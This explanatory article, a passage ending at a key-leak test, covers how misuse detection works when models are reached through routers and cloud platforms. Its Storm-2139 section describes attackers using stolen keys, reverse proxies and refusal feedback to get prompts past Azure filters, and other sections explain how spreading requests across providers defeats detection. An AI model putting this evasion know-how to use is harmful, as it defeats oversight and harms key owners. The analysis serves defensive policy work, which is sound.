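# Misuse detection on model routers and multi-model cloud platforms

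## How a request reaches a model through a cloud platform or a router

Misuse detection at AI companies means examining requests, outputs or patterns of use to find uses of a model that break the law or the terms of service. This is simplest for a company that trains a model, runs it on its own machines and sells access to it directly, because that company has both the text and the sender's account. But many requests now pass through an intermediary, either a cloud platform or a router. A cloud platform is a large cloud company's service that offers several developers' models under one account. A router takes a request through one interface and forwards it to one of many companies that run models. With an intermediary involved, the information that would reveal misuse may be split among two or three companies, and perhaps none of them has all of it.

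Amazon Bedrock is a typical cloud platform. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, describes it as a service where customers choose among many language models and receive a single bill. The firm lists Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) among Bedrock's competitors. OpenRouter is the best-known router. According to the Japanese technology editor 一色 in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*, its single interface offers more than 400 models run by more than 80 companies. A programmer can switch to another company's model by changing little more than the model's name in the code.

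The developer is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The host is the company whose machines run the model; it may be the developer, a cloud platform or a third party. The customer holds the account and pays, and the end user is the person or program whose request the customer passes on. OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* reports that software agents (programs that call a model repeatedly as they work through a task) overtook people as the main source of traffic on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026.

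### Four paths for one request

Suppose a small firm sells a translation application, and a user pastes in a letter to be translated into French. The application adds its own instructions to the letter and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to a model. The model returns a completion, here the French letter, which the application displays. The firm is the customer. The prompt's path determines what the other companies in the chain can find out.

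| Path | Who can read the text | Who knows the account holder | Who knows the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the developer | Application, developer | Developer | Application |
| Cloud platform runs the model | Application, cloud platform | Cloud platform | Application |
| Cloud platform passes the request to the developer's service | Application, developer, and the platform as far as the text crosses its interface | Cloud platform | Application |
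| Router | Application, router, host | Router | Application |

The last column never changes because only the application has a login or a name for the person with the letter, and the application may keep very little. For example, Zed's *AI Privacy* states that the makers of the code editor do not retain users' prompts or code by default. "Can read" means that a party has access to the text, whether or not its staff or software looks at it.

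On the direct path, the application sends the prompt to the developer with a key that identifies the firm's account. OpenAI by default writes abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The developer can therefore read the letter and look up the firm, but it cannot look up the person who pasted the letter in unless the firm sends something that identifies them.

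Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the models on Bedrock itself. In each region where Bedrock is available, AWS keeps a separate account for each model developer and copies the developer's software into it. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and developers cannot get into them. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and completions. AWS processes the text on its own machines and bills the customer. Anthropic makes an exception for what it calls Covered Models, for which it requires retention and monitoring on every platform because of their capabilities.

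Claude on Microsoft Foundry looks much the same to the firm but works quite differently, because Anthropic runs the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* explains that the firm signs in with a Microsoft identity and pays through a single Microsoft invoice. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, one on machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the other on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic operates the service under both. Microsoft also names Anthropic as the operator of the inference (the running of the model) and as the data processor, a term from data-protection law for a company that handles data on another's behalf.

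On Foundry, access to a request's text depends on who operates the service, not on who owns the machines. Even when a request runs on Azure machines, automatic safeguards can flag its content for review by Anthropic's trust and safety staff, as InfoQ (2026) notes from Microsoft's documentation, so text can leave Azure in exceptional cases.

The account holder remains Microsoft's customer. *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a post on Microsoft's forum from a user trying to establish what Anthropic retained, restates the documentation as saying that Microsoft manages identity, billing and the interface, while Anthropic processes prompts and completions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, from the preview period, called the arrangement "a commercial integration for billing and access". Anthropic receives the text, while Microsoft keeps the customer's identity,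 except for any identifiers the two companies agree to pass along.

With a router, the customer also may not know which company will receive the text. The customer names a model, and OpenRouter picks a host for it, by default based on price, availability and other factors. As 一色 points out, two calls to the same model may therefore go to different companies unless the customer fixes the destination. The host may be the model's developer, or a third party if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to run.

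That second case is common. OnlyCFO reports that models with published weights carry about 60% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, and companies measure use in tokens). Companies headquartered in the United States serve 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models. The Chinese developer is normally not involved in those exchanges.

The host that OpenRouter picks has to process the prompt to run the model, but the host's customer is OpenRouter, where the translation firm has its account. OpenRouter sorts hosts into tiers by what they keep. Some don't routinely store anything, some may hold prompts and responses only to prevent abuse, and others keep data for a stated period and may train on it.

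"Router" can also mean software that a company uses to choose which of its own models answers each question, perhaps a small, cheap model for an easy question and a large model for a hard one. The request stays inside that company, which still has the text, the account and the logs. The difficulties of an intermediary arise only with a router like OpenRouter, which passes the request to another company.

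### How much use passes through intermediaries

The available figures measure different things, and none covers all the paths. For cloud platforms, the most informative figure is the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Most of the rise had happened by 2025, when Amazon and Google alone brought in 47% of sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest.

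Customers who use Claude through accounts with other companies bring in 48% of Anthropic's revenue. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of requests, and the 48% combines platforms that run Claude themselves with platforms that pass requests to Anthropic, so it doesn't measure how much text Anthropic can read.

Routers instead publish how many tokens they process. OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion a week by late September 2026, according to figures its head of insights gave OnlyCFO. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports 172 trillion tokens for the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, but it mistakenly presents OpenRouter's traffic as the total for AI models worldwide. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* warns that OpenRouter is far from the whole market, because many firms get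 models directly from the developers or use the large clouds.

In late 2025, Aubakirova and Midha (2025), whose investment firm a16z backs OpenRouter, put OpenRouter's traffic at more than 1 trillion tokens a day and that of OpenAI's API alone at about 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter has since grown to around 25 trillion a day. At that scale it can observe a lot of model use, but one router's growth doesn't show what share of all use goes through routers.

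### What detection needs

Some misuse is clear from a single request. To recognise misuse spread over several requests, a company needs the text of the requests, a stable identity to tie them to, and a history of what was sent under that identity before.

In a harmless example, a school sets a five-question take-home exam and forbids outside help. A student asks a model all five questions, one at a time, over an afternoon. Pupils ask questions like these every day, and answering any one of them breaks no rules. Only the full set suggests cheating, because hardly anyone without the exam paper would ask exactly these five.

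Searching for the whole set of questions narrows the results far more than searching for any one of them. Suppose a company has a million active accounts and, for each of the five questions, one account in a hundred asks something similar on a given afternoon. A search for any single question then turns up 10,000 accounts, too many to be useful. If accounts chose each question independently of the others, a search for two particular questions would turn up 1,000,000 × (1/100)², or 100 accounts. A search for all five would turn up 1,000,000 × (1/100)⁵, or 0.0001 accounts, so a match would almost never be a coincidence.

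Real pupils do not pick questions independently, and a class that shares a textbook will ask overlapping ones, so there will be more innocent matches than this sum gives. A teacher writing the answer key would match perfectly. The pattern justifies a second look but falls well short of proof.

Metadata is the information about a request other than its text. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, used OpenRouter's metadata without access to prompts or completions. Their records gave the time of each request, the model and host, the number of tokens, the response time and whether the request called outside tools, and they inferred the customer's region from the billing location. A record like that would show the student as an account with five short requests in one afternoon, which is also how it would show somebody asking about recipes.

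A company can discard the text of a request or an output but keep labels that describe its content. These labels come from a classifier, an automated system that might, for instance, mark a request as likely to concern a cyberattack. The topic statistics in *State of AI* come from a classifier unrelated to misuse, but it illustrates how labelling works. It reads up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and returns a category, such as programming, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The study ignored labels that scored below 0.5. In the exam example, labels would reveal too little, because five requests labelled "schoolwork" could come from any of a great many pupils.

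A developer cannot always tell which requests come from the same person. If all five questions arrive without an account attached, the developer cannot tell whether one student asked them or five did. An account can also cover too many people. If the student uses a tutoring application with a thousand pupils, the developer's only customer is the tutoring firm, which would send all five questions on any ordinary day. Aubakirova and colleagues had a similar problem when they mapped use by country, because a large organisation may put activity from several regions on one bill. A determined student can also open five accounts.

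Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the history of past requests. It is a commitment not to store prompts and outputs after processing a request, though legal exceptions can apply. OpenAI grants it to customers on approval, and Microsoft advertises it for sensitive work with Claude on Foundry. On a router, ZDR works as a filter. When a customer turns it on, OpenRouter sends their requests only to hosts that do not store them.

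Software can still examine text sent under ZDR. OpenRouter screens requests for child sexual abuse material as they pass through, including ZDR traffic, and may keep what it flags. A company could likewise run a classifier over each exam question as it arrives and correctly find each one innocent, but it could not compare the fifth with the first four because those would already have been deleted. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for a policy it knew would be unpopular. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) reports that business customers of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models must keep 30 days of prompts and responses so that software can scan them for signs of sophisticated attacks.

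This assumes that the student uses only one company. The student could instead send two questions directly to one developer, two to a model on Bedrock and one through a router. Each company may have the text, an account and a full month of logs, but none would have more than two of the five questions. On the numbers above, two questions leave the student among a hundred innocent accounts. If the student sends all five through one router account to three developers' models, the developers are no better able to identify the student, but the router receives the whole set from one customer. Judging those requests together is called cross-model detection, and the router can attempt it only if it has kept enough of the content to recognise that the questions belong together.

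## What developers can see when a cloud company hosts their models

When a student sends two exam questions to a model on Amazon Bedrock, the model's developer normally has no record of them to search. Anthropic would receive both questions if the student sent them to Claude on Microsoft Foundry, because Anthropic runs the model there.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell some services where a model's developer sees nothing of customers' use and others where it sees something. The common claim that developers see nothing when customers reach their models through a cloud platform therefore has to be checked for each service.

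### Amazon: Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS

AWS keeps developers out of Bedrock with separate accounts that it calls "model deployment accounts". An AWS account is a closed-off area of Amazon's cloud with its own permissions, and developers have no permissions for these accounts.

Amazon Bedrock hosts what AWS calls a "deep copy" of the developer's software, meaning a copy that shares nothing with the original. Customers' prompts go to this copy, and the traffic stays inside the AWS network, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

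These accounts are a stronger barrier than a developer's promise not to read prompts. A developer that ran the service itself could make exceptions to that promise without anyone's help, but on Bedrock it gets the text only if AWS or the customer sends it. The evidence for this is AWS's own description of its systems, though AWS has made the same commitment in several places and Anthropic's documentation is consistent with it.

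In its short support answer, AWS also tells customers that Bedrock does not store their inputs and outputs. That can no longer be true for Covered Models, because Anthropic requires retention for them on every platform.

The deployment accounts also separate the developers from one another, but the Bedrock team runs all of them. AWS is therefore the company most likely to be able to compare what a customer asks of Claude with what the same customer asks of another company's model on Bedrock.

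Since May 2026, AWS customers have had a second way to buy Claude, under a confusingly similar name. Claude Platform on AWS gives them Anthropic's own service through their AWS account. AWS (2026) said in its announcement that Anthropic operates the service and that customer data is processed outside the AWS security boundary. AWS checks the customer's credentials and sends the bill. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic is the data processor for prompts and completions, and AWS handles billing and identity metadata.

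Anthropic also learns a good deal about who sends the requests. Signing up creates a new "organization" in Anthropic's systems, tied to the customer's AWS account. The customer gives an owner's email address and fills in a form with the organisation's name, type, country and intended use of Claude. After that, every request carries the identifier of a workspace inside the organisation, and an AWS gateway forwards Anthropic a signed token that authenticates the sender. Anthropic can therefore connect a customer's requests over time, much as it can for customers who buy directly.

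However, the new organisation is separate from any that the customer already has with Anthropic. A firm that buys Claude both directly and through AWS therefore has two histories, and a suspicious pattern could be split between them. Anthropic might be able to match them by name or email address, but it does not describe doing so. Customers can also run the same work on Bedrock and on Claude Platform, and switch to one when the other fails. A customer who switched to Bedrock would seem to Anthropic to have stopped the work.

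Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only data processor. AWS tells customers that it does not share their Bedrock data with Anthropic or any third party, and that on Claude Platform, Anthropic processes the data. Both companies' pages make clear which company has the text, but an employee who has only heard that the firm "uses Claude on AWS" will not know whether Anthropic has it.

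### Microsoft: OpenAI's models and Claude in one catalogue

Foundry's catalogue contains models under several arrangements, and the contrast is sharpest between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's.

OpenAI's models are among those that Microsoft calls Azure Direct Models and runs in its own Azure environment. Microsoft promises that prompts, completions and training data are not available to OpenAI or the other developers of these models, and that the models do not interact with any service those developers operate, such as OpenAI's own API. If Microsoft's abuse checks lead to human review, the reviewers are Microsoft employees. OpenAI therefore has no equivalent of its own API's abuse monitoring logs for GPT models used on Foundry.

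Microsoft makes a similar promise for other companies' models that it hosts and sells by the token. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older "classic" version of the Foundry portal, says that Microsoft is the data processor and does not share prompts or outputs with the model's developer. But Microsoft may give the developer the customer's contact information and transaction details, including how much the customer uses the model, so that the developer can contact the customer. The developer may therefore know that a translation firm uses its model heavily without knowing what the firm translates.

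Customers can also run a model from the catalogue on virtual machines they manage, or download it and run it wherever they like. The customer then controls the machines that process the text, and the developer is not involved in the exchange unless the customer arranges it.

Claude is different because Microsoft does not run it. In documentation from the preview period, Microsoft classed Claude as a "Non-Microsoft Product" that customers buy through the Azure Marketplace, its shop for other companies' software. All Claude models on Foundry ran on Anthropic's infrastructure at that time. According to an earlier version of the privacy documentation for Claude, which predates Azure hosting, Microsoft provided the API endpoint (the address to which customers send requests) and Anthropic processed the requests.

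In that documentation, Microsoft also told customers that it would share their contact information and usage volume with Anthropic, so Microsoft would not be the only company that knew who the customers were. Microsoft did not explain whether Anthropic could connect those contact details to particular requests. If it could, Anthropic would have both the text of a request and the name of the customer who sent it.

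In mid-2026 Microsoft added an option to run Claude on Azure machines, labelled "Hosted on Azure". Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reported that Anthropic still sells and operates the models there. By default, customers get Azure hosting for the models that support it, which include some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Anthropic's most capable families, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

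In an Azure-hosted deployment, any text that Anthropic retains stays in Azure storage, including content that its safety systems have flagged for Anthropic to review. Records without prompts or completions, such as classifier scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data, go to Anthropic's own systems outside Azure.

If a classifier running on Azure gives a prompt a high score for cyberattack content, the score and an identifier go to Anthropic's systems, while the prompt stays on Azure, where an Anthropic reviewer can read it. Repeated high scores under one identifier could help Anthropic identify an account even without the text, although Anthropic does not specify which identifiers it receives.

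InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* concludes that flagged text can leave Azure for review, which is hard to reconcile with the text being stored on Azure. Both can be true if Anthropic's staff read the stored text from outside Azure, but the published descriptions don't make clear whether they do. The difference is serious for a bank that must know where its data is, but it matters less for misuse detection, because Anthropic's staff can read what its systems flag either way.

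Anthropic receives every prompt, not just the flagged text, because its service has to process a prompt to answer it. Flagging determines which prompts a person may look at afterwards.

Each response from an Anthropic model on Foundry includes two request numbers, one for Anthropic's systems and one for Azure's. Anthropic asks customers to quote both when they need support, so that staff can find the request in both systems. The numbers are meant for troubleshooting, but an investigator with both could connect Microsoft's record of the customer to Anthropic's record of the prompt.

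### Google: what a partner receives by default

Google now sells Claude in two versions, whose names are clearer than Amazon's. In the "Google managed" version, Google operates the service and Google's rules govern the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google Cloud describes the "Anthropic managed" version as access to Anthropic's own platform, with Google's credentials and billing. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* states that both run on Google's machines, so here too the location of the hardware does not reliably show who has the text.

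In the Google-managed version, Anthropic receives prompts only if the customer turns on sharing. Under Google Cloud's procedure, someone with authority to bind the customer first accepts the Advanced AI Safety Addendum for the project, which is Google's unit for grouping a customer's work. An administrator then names Anthropic as the recipient in the settings for a particular model. Google then passes the logged prompts and responses to Anthropic in real time and in a tamper-proof form.

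Google also lets customers share data only with the company that published the model, so a customer cannot arrange for Anthropic to receive its requests to Gemini or GPT. If a project is inside a security perimeter that restricts where data may go, Google blocks sharing by default, and the customer has to file a support case to allow it.

Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because Anthropic requires it. The setting is off by default.

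The sharing setting applies to each model separately, so Anthropic may receive only part of a customer's traffic. If the student sends three exam questions to Fable 5 and two to Opus through the same Google project, with sharing on only for Fable, Anthropic receives just the first three. Google runs both models and could have all five if it keeps them.

What OpenAI can see on Google's platform is less clear. Google counts several OpenAI families, including GPT Astra and GPT Sol, as "Advanced AI" and logs all their prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Google Cloud says that "Google and Model Providers" use automated tools to analyse such logs, which suggests that OpenAI has some part in examining the text. Yet Anthropic is the only partner that Google Cloud lists for the sharing feature. Google's wording could also fit an arrangement in which OpenAI supplies a classifier that Google runs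 on its own machines. OpenAI might then receive a warning without the prompt, or nothing at all.

Google also does not list the fields in a shared log, so it is unclear whether Anthropic receives the customer's name, a project number or some substitute identifier. If a substitute stayed the same across requests, Anthropic could link the requests to one customer but would need Google's help to identify that customer.

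### Where the common claim holds

The table compares the paths for ordinary models. Anthropic's rules for Covered Models can change the entries for Bedrock and the Google-managed service.

| Service | Who runs the model | Who can read prompts by default | What else the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, through automated checks | No access to Bedrock's logs; AWS lists no customer metadata that it passes on |
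| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Organisation's name, type, country and intended use; owner's email; workspace identifier |
| Azure Direct Models on Foundry, including OpenAI's | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft lists none |
| Other models that Microsoft hosts and sells by the token | Microsoft | Microsoft | Possibly contact details and usage volume |
| Claude on Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic, on Azure machines | Anthropic | Classifier scores, identifiers, usage and billing data |
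| Claude on Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic | Contact details and usage volume, under Microsoft's preview-period terms |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google | Google gives no full list |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic, on Google's machines | Anthropic, as operator | Google and Anthropic give no full list |

In the four rows where the cloud company runs the model, developers cannot see the text. These rows include ordinary use of Claude on Bedrock and of OpenAI's models on Foundry. To find misuse in this traffic, a developer must rely on the cloud company to look for it and report it.

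Anthropic can receive conversation data when it runs the service itself, even if customers log in and pay through another company. *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026), a question on Microsoft's forum, quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Cowork product, which limits the assurance "no conversation data sent to Anthropic" to Google's platform and Bedrock and expressly excludes Foundry. The question dates from April 2026, before Azure hosting, but InfoQ found in July that the assurance still did not cover Foundry. Some customers act on this difference. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry, although other firms in the same discussion use OpenAI's models on Azure.

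A single Foundry account can send some requests that reach the model's developer and others that don't. If the student sends three exam questions to a GPT model and two to Claude, OpenAI receives none of them and Anthropic receives two, which are too few to single the student out. Microsoft processes the three GPT questions itself and provides the entry point for the other two, so it is better placed than either developer to connect all five, if it can examine and keep what passes through to Claude.

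A developer that never receives a prompt may still learn who its customers are, often because it has a say in admitting them. When Claude 3 was current, a reply on Google's community forum, *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, explained that customers had to submit their Google account and project number on a form, and that Google shared the relevant details with Anthropic for approval. The sign-up process may have changed since then, but some models still require the developer's approval. Microsoft notes that access to Mythos on Foundry is at Anthropic's sole discretion. On Google's platform, some developers offer exemptions from the logging of Advanced AI models, which Google Cloud grants only with the developer's approval.

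A developer that knows a customer's identity can refuse someone it has already banned elsewhere, if that person applies under the same name. Identity is much less useful for detecting new misuse. The developer might see from usage volume that a small firm has gone from two million tokens a month to two hundred million, but it would need the text, or a report from the cloud company, to tell whether the firm is translating an archive or writing fraudulent letters in bulk.

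## How cloud platforms look for abuse

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all use automated classifiers to look for misuse of the models they run. They then look more closely at some of what the classifiers flag, and can suspend customers who break the rules. They differ a good deal in how much text they keep and which customers they exempt. All three attribute a request to the account that sent it, so if someone steals an account's key, they attribute the thief's requests to the account's owner.

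### Microsoft

Microsoft applies two systems to Azure Direct Models, the group that includes OpenAI's models. Guardrails, which Microsoft used to call content filters, check each request while the model is answering it and can block the answer. Abuse monitoring looks for customers who repeatedly break the rules, and those customers can lose access.

Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), submitted to a federal court, describes the guardrails. Classifiers check the prompt and the completion for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each category on four levels from safe to high. An optional classifier gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether the user is attempting a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. By default, the service holds text back until the classifiers have checked it, but customers can choose to receive the text immediately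 and the results later. Customers can also set their own severity thresholds, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the guardrails off.

Microsoft also uses the classifiers' ratings to monitor for abuse. It scores a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Suppose the translation firm sends 10,000 letters in a day and the classifiers mark six as violent because they quote threats the writers had received. Another customer sends 200 variations of one jailbreak in an hour. The second customer should score much higher, since Microsoft gives repeated jailbreak attempts as an example of intentional behaviour. Microsoft does not publish the formula or the score that triggers a review.

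Microsoft may then sample the flagged text for review. By default, a language model checks the first finding against the sample, and the monitoring system does not store the text the model processes. A Microsoft employee may take over if the model's confidence is too low in a complicated case, or if automated review is unavailable. These employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They need a manager's approval and look up individual requests by number.

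If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem, for instance by blocking one of its own users. Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access if it does not deal with the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

It is less clear how much text Microsoft keeps. In February 2025 it told the court that it stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Its later documentation mentions storage only for human review and gives no period. Microsoft may now keep less, but the newer wording is also less exact.

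The difference could affect whether anyone can identify the student with the five exam questions. No classifier for hate or violence would flag the questions, so all five would be in a full 30-day record but not in a store of flagged text. But even under the older arrangement, reviewers could open only what the system had flagged.

Customers that do not want Microsoft's employees to read their text, or have no right to allow it, can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft considers only customers and partners that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme, so a small firm that signed up online would normally not qualify. Microsoft may also set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

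Once Microsoft approves a customer, it stops human review and no longer stores text for monitoring. Microsoft sometimes describes this as turning abuse monitoring off, but that is misleading because algorithms and language models may still check prompts and completions as they pass through. If these checks suggest severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may slow down or suspend the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review to reduce that risk. Turning off the guardrails requires separate approval.

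To recognise recurring abuse without storing text, the system must keep some other information between requests, perhaps a count of high scores. Microsoft does not describe what it keeps. It warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

Microsoft also does not say whether it combines signals from different models. It separates stored text by "resource", a unit that the customer sets up in Azure and can contain several models. In 2024, when the system covered only OpenAI's models, Microsoft said that abuse monitoring analysed use by resource. If it still does, flagged requests to two models in one resource could count towards the same score, and a customer could split the score by using two resources. But Microsoft also refers to abuse "in the customer's subscription", which can contain many resources, so it may combine signals from several resources when it decides on a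 penalty.

None of this applies to Claude on Foundry, which is not an Azure Direct Model. Two companies screen a customer who uses both GPT and Claude there, and Microsoft does not mention combining their results.

### Google

Google rewrote its Google Cloud rules between August and November 2026, and the newest version has separate procedures for three groups of models. Most of Google's own models are in the ordinary group. The second group, "Google Frontier Model", includes a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. The third, "Advanced AI", consists of certain Anthropic and OpenAI models, for which Google logs everything.

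For the ordinary group, classifiers check for signs that a customer is breaking Google's policies. If they find suspicious activity that needs investigating, Google may log the customer's prompts and keep them for up to 90 days. That is three times as long as for Advanced AI models, but Google should log far less text, because it logs prompts only after finding suspicious activity. Google does not make clear whether it logs only the suspicious prompts or also what the customer sends afterwards. Prompts sent before the classifiers flagged the activity would presumably be missing, so an investigator might have the last request in a series without the ones that led up to it.

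Google employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. If the customer does not correct the behaviour, or the abuse is severe or recurring, Google may suspend or end access to the Agent Platform or to Google Cloud services generally. A firm that also keeps its website and databases with Google could lose access to those too.

The logging applies only to customers who use Google Cloud under its standard terms of service. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract used mostly by larger organisations, are exempt by default. Google might therefore log a suspicious prompt from the small translation firm but not the same prompt from a multinational bank. The exemption may have commercial reasons, but it complicates misuse detection because a large company's account can have thousands of employees and applications behind it. The exemption mentions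 only the logging of prompts, and Google does not specify whether its classifiers still examine an exempt customer's requests.

In August 2026, Google Cloud also let other customers request an exception through a form, and it promised not to store any prompts from an account after approving its request. The November version of the rules for ordinary models doesn't include the form. Google may still grant exceptions privately, but it no longer publishes a procedure for requesting them.

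The new version also leaves out older Claude models. It presents the 90-day procedure as applying to Google's own models, and the Advanced AI procedure covers only some models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google probably screens older Claude models too, since it says it uses its abuse monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms, but it does not specify how.

Google does not say whether it combines signals across models. It can suspend a customer from the whole platform, so it would be natural for it to consider everything the customer has done there. But it does not keep the same records for every model. Suppose the student sends three exam questions to OpenAI's GPT Sol, an Advanced AI model, and the other two to an ordinary Gemini model. Google will keep the first three for up to 30 days, but it will probably not log the other two, because nothing about them is suspicious. In that case, an investigator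 who searched both sets of records would find only three of the five questions.

### Amazon

Amazon also changed its published rules during 2026. In early June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system. Classifiers labelled inputs and outputs by type of harm and level of confidence, and AWS used the labels to find likely violations and recurring behaviour. Nobody at AWS read the text, and Bedrock did not store it.

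A system that discards requests can still detect repetition. If a classifier labels 40 of an account's requests in a week as incitement to violence, AWS can count those labels after it has discarded the requests.

By October, AWS had replaced this description with rules for particular models. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, if AWS's classifiers flag traffic, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically. The exceptions are four gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI has published. For Anthropic's Fable models, AWS keeps all traffic. It shares none of the retained text with the developers.

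ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the 30-day storage to the AWS Service Terms of 1 June 2026, so the technical documentation seems to have lagged behind the contract. AWS's *Data retention* says that nothing has changed for Claude models released before Fable 5. For those models, AWS still appears to rely on information its systems gather while processing a request.

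Eligible customers can ask AWS for full zero data retention (ZDR) on the OpenAI models. Any customer can also set its own account to ZDR. Bedrock then returns an error if the account calls a model that requires retention, so no text is retained by accident, but the customer cannot use those models.

When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the customer's AWS account to ask how the customer uses Bedrock and whether that use complies with the terms. AWS may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the rules or does not reply. A company can therefore lose access because the address is out of date or nobody reads its mail, and AWS advises customers to keep the address current and monitored.

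The October rules mention review by AWS staff only for flagged Fable traffic and suspected child sexual abuse material. They mention only automated analysis for OpenAI's models and do not explain who or what decides to send the email.

AWS does not say whether it combines signals from different models, though it could do so by matching requests from the same account. According to the June description, AWS had one step for finding recurring behaviour, and its classifiers might run on both Amazon's models and other companies'. That fits either a single tally for each account or a separate tally for each model. The October version no longer explains how AWS finds patterns.

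### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

All these systems treat the account holder as responsible for what the account sends. In practice, a program often identifies itself only with an API key. Microsoft's complaint describes its keys as strings of 52 random letters and numbers, and anyone who has one can send requests as the customer. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run software that searches for them. A copied key still works for its owner, who may not notice the theft until the bill arrives. According to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, thieves can sell access to the models on Bedrock while the account holder pays for the use.

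In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content with OpenAI's models on Azure. In the account records, the activity appeared to come from the customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft learned that the keys had been stolen only after investigating further. It tracks the network responsible as Storm-2139, and in December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia.

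Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted them and sold access, and users who made images, many of them sexual fakes of celebrities.

According to the complaint, a user typed a description of an image into a program called de3u. The program sent it to a reverse proxy, which is a server that passes on requests so that the sender never contacts the destination directly. The proxy forwarded the request to Azure with a stolen key, so Azure treated it as coming from a paying customer. The image went back through the proxy to the user. The software also reported when Azure refused a prompt, which helped users find wording the filters would accept. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images.

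A proxy of this kind defeats account-based detection in two ways. The victim's account history mixes its own legitimate work with strangers' requests. One stranger's requests may also be spread over several victims, because the proxy had a list of Azure addresses it could send traffic to. If the student used such a service, the five exam questions could arrive from the accounts of five unrelated companies. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one proxy had more than 3,500 users, and Microsoft published the figure without confirming it.

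Content classifiers would have missed some of the theft. Microsoft believes that three of the unnamed defendants broke into its systems and misused somebody else's account, but apparently did not generate anything against its rules.

According to the complaint, two defendants had proxies for several other companies' AI services as well as Azure, and a third had one for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Each cloud company could investigate the thefts from its own customers, but it could not tell from its own account records what the same people did elsewhere.

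Most of these details come from Microsoft, which is a party to the case. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) independently records the lawsuit and a judge's decision to let Microsoft seize a website that the company said the group used. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, whom it placed in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's later summary, in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, reports a court order to seize the group's domains but no final judgment on the claims.

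Microsoft also doesn't explain in the complaint what alerted it in July 2024. It might have been the classifiers, a jump in usage or a customer's call about a strange bill. The case is good evidence that the first account under suspicion can belong to a victim, but much weaker evidence that abuse monitoring works. Microsoft doesn't give a date for the first theft, so there is no way to tell how long detection took.

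### How long a stolen key can go on working

Permiso, a security company, had clients whose AWS keys had been exposed, but none of them had recorded the prompts sent to Bedrock. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes how the company set up a test AWS account with recording switched on. On 25 June 2024, Permiso left a key to the account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Strangers were trying the key on Bedrock within minutes.

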